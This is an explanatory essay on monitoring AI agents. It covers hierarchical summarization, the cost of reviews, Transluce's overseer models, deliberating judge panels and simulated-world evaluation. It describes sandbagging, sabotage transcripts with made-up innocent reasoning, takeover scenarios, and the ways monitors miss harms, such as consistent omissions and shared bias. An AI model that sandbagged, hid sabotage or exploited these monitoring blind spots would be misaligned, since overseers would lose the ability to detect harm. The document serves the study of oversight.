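Anthropic uses Clio to look across many users and a second system to look closely at one. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the second system, which was designed for a version of Claude that operates a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern of requests distinguishes the two.

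A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and a model uses them to write a report on the user's overall activity. The report sorts the activity by type, rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions. A reviewer who agrees that a report looks suspicious reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

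People judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the reports is harder to measure. Their reviewers found the reports highly reliable, but checked the original interactions only when a report looked suspicious. This procedure can reveal false alarms, but it provides little evidence about harms that the summaries left out.

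An outside test in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found a much smaller benefit. Monitors of computer-using agents were right 72% of the time on average, and hierarchical summaries improved this by at most 4%. But the benchmark tests whether a monitor recognizes a harmful task, while summaries should help most with patterns spread over many interactions.

Details that the summarizer consistently omits can hide a pattern that would survive occasional random omissions. If the summarizer overlooks the recipient's address in one email out of 50, a report based on 300 emails will still show that the assistant keeps writing to a former contractor. But if it always leaves addresses out, because nothing in its instructions makes them seem important, the report will miss the pattern however many emails it covers.

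### What a careful judgment costs

In a blog post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that cost is a more central problem for scalable oversight than actions beyond human understanding, which researchers often present as the main difficulty. He expects that people could judge most actions of the first very powerful systems if they investigated each for long enough, but that the systems will take too many actions for anyone to afford this. Better oversight methods would let reviewers find subtler problems within the same budget per action. He accepts that the distinction between the two problems disappears for an action so subtle that judging it would take more than the whole project's budget.

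The company therefore has to choose the number of judgments and their quality together. Suppose a one-hour review of a run is always right, while a five-minute review catches half of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. To detect the rise in harmful runs from 1.0% to 1.2%, the company needs 43,000 long reviews or about 248,000 short ones per version. The short reviews take roughly 21,000 hours, half as many as the long ones. But they flag about 1.5% of runs when only 1.0% are harmful, and they give reviewers little idea of what went wrong. Short reviews are therefore more efficient for detecting a trend, but long reviews are better for finding out how serious the problem is.

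Shlegeris suggests that developers may eventually prefer a few very expensive judgments, if larger models learn more from each one. He also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgments a budget buys, from latency, the time each one takes. Latency matters when an assistant has to wait for permission to act, but it hardly matters for a monthly verdict on the assistant's policy, so aggregate judgments can use methods too slow for approving individual actions.

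### Models trained to oversee other models

The research organization Transluce wants to reduce the work involved in aggregate judgments with tools and models built for oversight. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes two of them. Docent turns a rough description of a behavior, such as flattering the user, into a detailed rubric that a model can apply to large numbers of transcripts. Experts can correct the rubric before anyone relies on the results. Investigator agents start from a rubric and search for situations that produce the behavior. One of them found a prompt that led an open model to encourage self-harm. Schwettmann notes that such a search shows a failure can happen, but not how likely the situation is in real use. Transluce hopes to estimate that from user data or simulated users.

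Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a single model trained to answer questions about another model, which it calls the subject. The plan is to turn each question into a runnable experiment. To ask when the subject *sandbags*, meaning that it deliberately performs worse when it is being evaluated, a program would:

1. take a description of a type of task and generate 20 tasks that fit it;
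2. give each task to the subject twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without;
3. have a judge model rate the answers from 0 to 10;
4. report whether the unlabeled answers scored at least about 1.5 points higher on average.

Anyone can run this program forward, from a type of task to a result. The overseer would learn to work backward, from "the gap is large" to the types of task likely to produce a large gap. Transluce would train it on about 100,000 such programs, most of them adapted from published research, with about 10,000 inputs each, for a total of a billion examples and roughly a trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to search for rare cases, and further training would teach it to translate ordinary questions into programs. It would return the program with its answer, so that a person could check the answer by running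 the experiment.

This plan has no results yet. Transluce intends to start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single tasks, and to scale up only if training on many kinds of experiment improves performance on each kind.

The strongest part of the proposal is that the experiment can be rerun, because a search over many hypotheses will always turn up some flukes. Suppose the subject never sandbags, and the ratings of its answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two averages of 20 ratings each then has a standard error of 0.63, and it exceeds 1.5 by chance in about 0.9% of experiments. Out of 10,000 types of task, about 88 would appear to show sandbagging, and on average fewer than one of those would do so again with fresh tasks.

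Transluce writes that its training data "can never be 'wrong'", because the recorded answer is whatever the program returned. That is true of the program's output, but the program usually relies on a judge model. If the judge scores longer answers higher and the subject writes less when the label is present, the program will report sandbagging on every run, and the overseer will learn to predict the judge's mistake accurately.

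### Judges that confer

A group of judges may correct some of one judge's errors. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested this on 50 transcripts of an agent doing office work. In 25 of them, the agent also pursued a hidden malicious goal and displayed made-up innocent reasoning. The judges were three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each judge first rated the transcript from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certainly harmful). The three then discussed it in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, until they agreed on a rating or completed ten rounds. Each transcript received 18 individual ratings and six group verdicts.

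In 19 of 25 cases, the average of the six group verdicts on the sabotage transcripts was closer to the truth than the average of the 18 separate ratings. The group verdicts were also more accurate than the averages of the members' first ratings, so discussion improved accuracy more than averaging alone did. When the judges rated the transcripts again in private, they nearly always kept the group's verdict.

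The study measures how close the ratings came to 0 or 10. It doesn't report how many more sabotaged runs a company would catch at a given threshold. No harmless transcript had an average rating above 3, which Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues interpret as no increase in false alarms. But with only 25 harmless transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%, which is far too high for most monitoring.

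They also asked whether the judges have to be different models. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, but this comparison was not run on the agent transcripts. A single good judge can also match a mixed group. Claude's separate ratings were slightly more accurate than the groups' verdicts on sabotage, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini was the best of the three at counting disks and the worst at detecting sabotage, so a company that chose a judge based on another task could choose badly. The best reason to use a mixed group is that the company doesn't have to know in advance which judge is best.

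### Trying out the training process in simulated worlds

Every method so far judges one trained model by what it has already done. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes judging the program that trains the model instead. Developers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and inhabitants. They would run the training program in each world, release the resulting model there and let the simulation continue. A short program written for each world would then check whether things had gone wrong, for example because the model had taken control or someone had used it to kill everyone.

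This allows an overseer to judge the states that a policy leads to over years, including states that nobody could safely let an agent reach in reality. It also samples different models from the same training program, whereas the other methods hold the model fixed. If a training program produces a dangerous model one time in 50, a million clean runs of one good model count as only one observation for predicting whether the next model will be dangerous.

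Kalai's guarantee is statistical. If the training program succeeds in enough worlds drawn from some distribution, it will probably succeed in another world from the same distribution. By the rule of three, 300 worlds without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such worlds end badly. But that takes 300 complete training runs, and Kalai acknowledges that the method needs to become far more efficient.

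The guarantee covers the real world only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Kalai argues that a wide range of worlds is safer than one careful imitation, because an inaccurate imitation provides no guarantee. But people would build all the worlds with similar knowledge and tools, so every world could leave out the same thing. If none of the simulated companies has a forgotten address on its mailing list, 300 successes are no evidence that the agent would handle one correctly. Similarly, if the people who write the tests for failure overlook a kind of harm, runs that cause it will count as successes in every world.

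### Errors that all judges share

Averaging more judgments reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and every judge misses the same 40% of the harmful runs, perhaps because those actions look routine. The estimated rate will settle at 0.6%. Its standard error is 0.08 percentage points after 10,000 runs and 0.008 after a million, so more runs make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1%.

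More judges don't solve this either. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's error on a run, and $\rho$ the correlation between two judges' errors. The average of $m$ judges then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, averaging three judges leaves 73% of the variance, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 60%. Using different models helps to the extent that it lowers $\rho$, but many models learn from similar text and human ratings.

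Measuring the bias requires comparing the judges' verdicts with more reliable ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement in AI companies, in which monitors read the transcripts of internal agents after the fact and people examine what the monitors flag. This review shows how many flags are wrong but not what the monitors missed, so people also have to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

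The table shows this for a million runs, 1% of them harmful, and a judge that flags 80% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 |
| Harmful | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Runs that people read | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful runs they can expect to find | 139 | 6 |

Scaling the findings up to each group's full size gives an estimate of 10,000 harmful runs, with a standard error of about 1,000. The judge's bias doesn't affect this estimate, because the judge only sorts the runs and people decide which are harmful. If people read 4,000 runs without this sorting, the standard error would be about 1,600.

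Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the six harmful runs in the right-hand column. If the readers found three, the company would estimate that the judge missed about 940 harmful runs, and if they found ten, about 3,100. To detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% this way, people would still have to read about 17,000 runs per version, even if they divided their reading between flagged and unflagged runs in the best proportion. That is well below 43,000, but far more than a few thousand a month.

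Random audits are unlikely to find catastrophes that occur once in a million runs, because a sample of 3,000 unflagged runs would almost never include one. Companies can instead plant harmful transcripts and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI says OpenAI and Anthropic do this. If a monitor catches 320 of 400 planted cases, its detection rate for cases of that kind is between about 76% and 84%. The rate may be lower for real harms, because people plant only the kinds of harm they have already imagined. Companies can therefore also check how many of the harms discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, the monitor had flagged. If it had flagged only half of them, the company should trust that lower figure more, although customers complain mainly about harms they can see.

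An audit also corrects a bias only if the auditors don't share it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people who rated a chatbot before learning whether it had told them the truth scored the misleading version slightly higher than the honest one. Adding more auditors with the same information would have confirmed the error. Auditors need evidence that the judge lacked, such as the state of the files a week later or a list of who received an email. A company mainly needs money to collect this evidence for a sample of its own agents' runs, but auditors of private conversations would also need permission to read text that Clio was built to hide from them.

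The company would have to repeat the audit for each new version of the assistant, because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. If the new version's writing style raises the false-alarm rate from 5.0% to 5.2%, flags increase by about 0.2 percentage points even if the rate of harm stays the same. That is more than the 0.15 points that the real rise in harm from 1.0% to 1.2% would have added.
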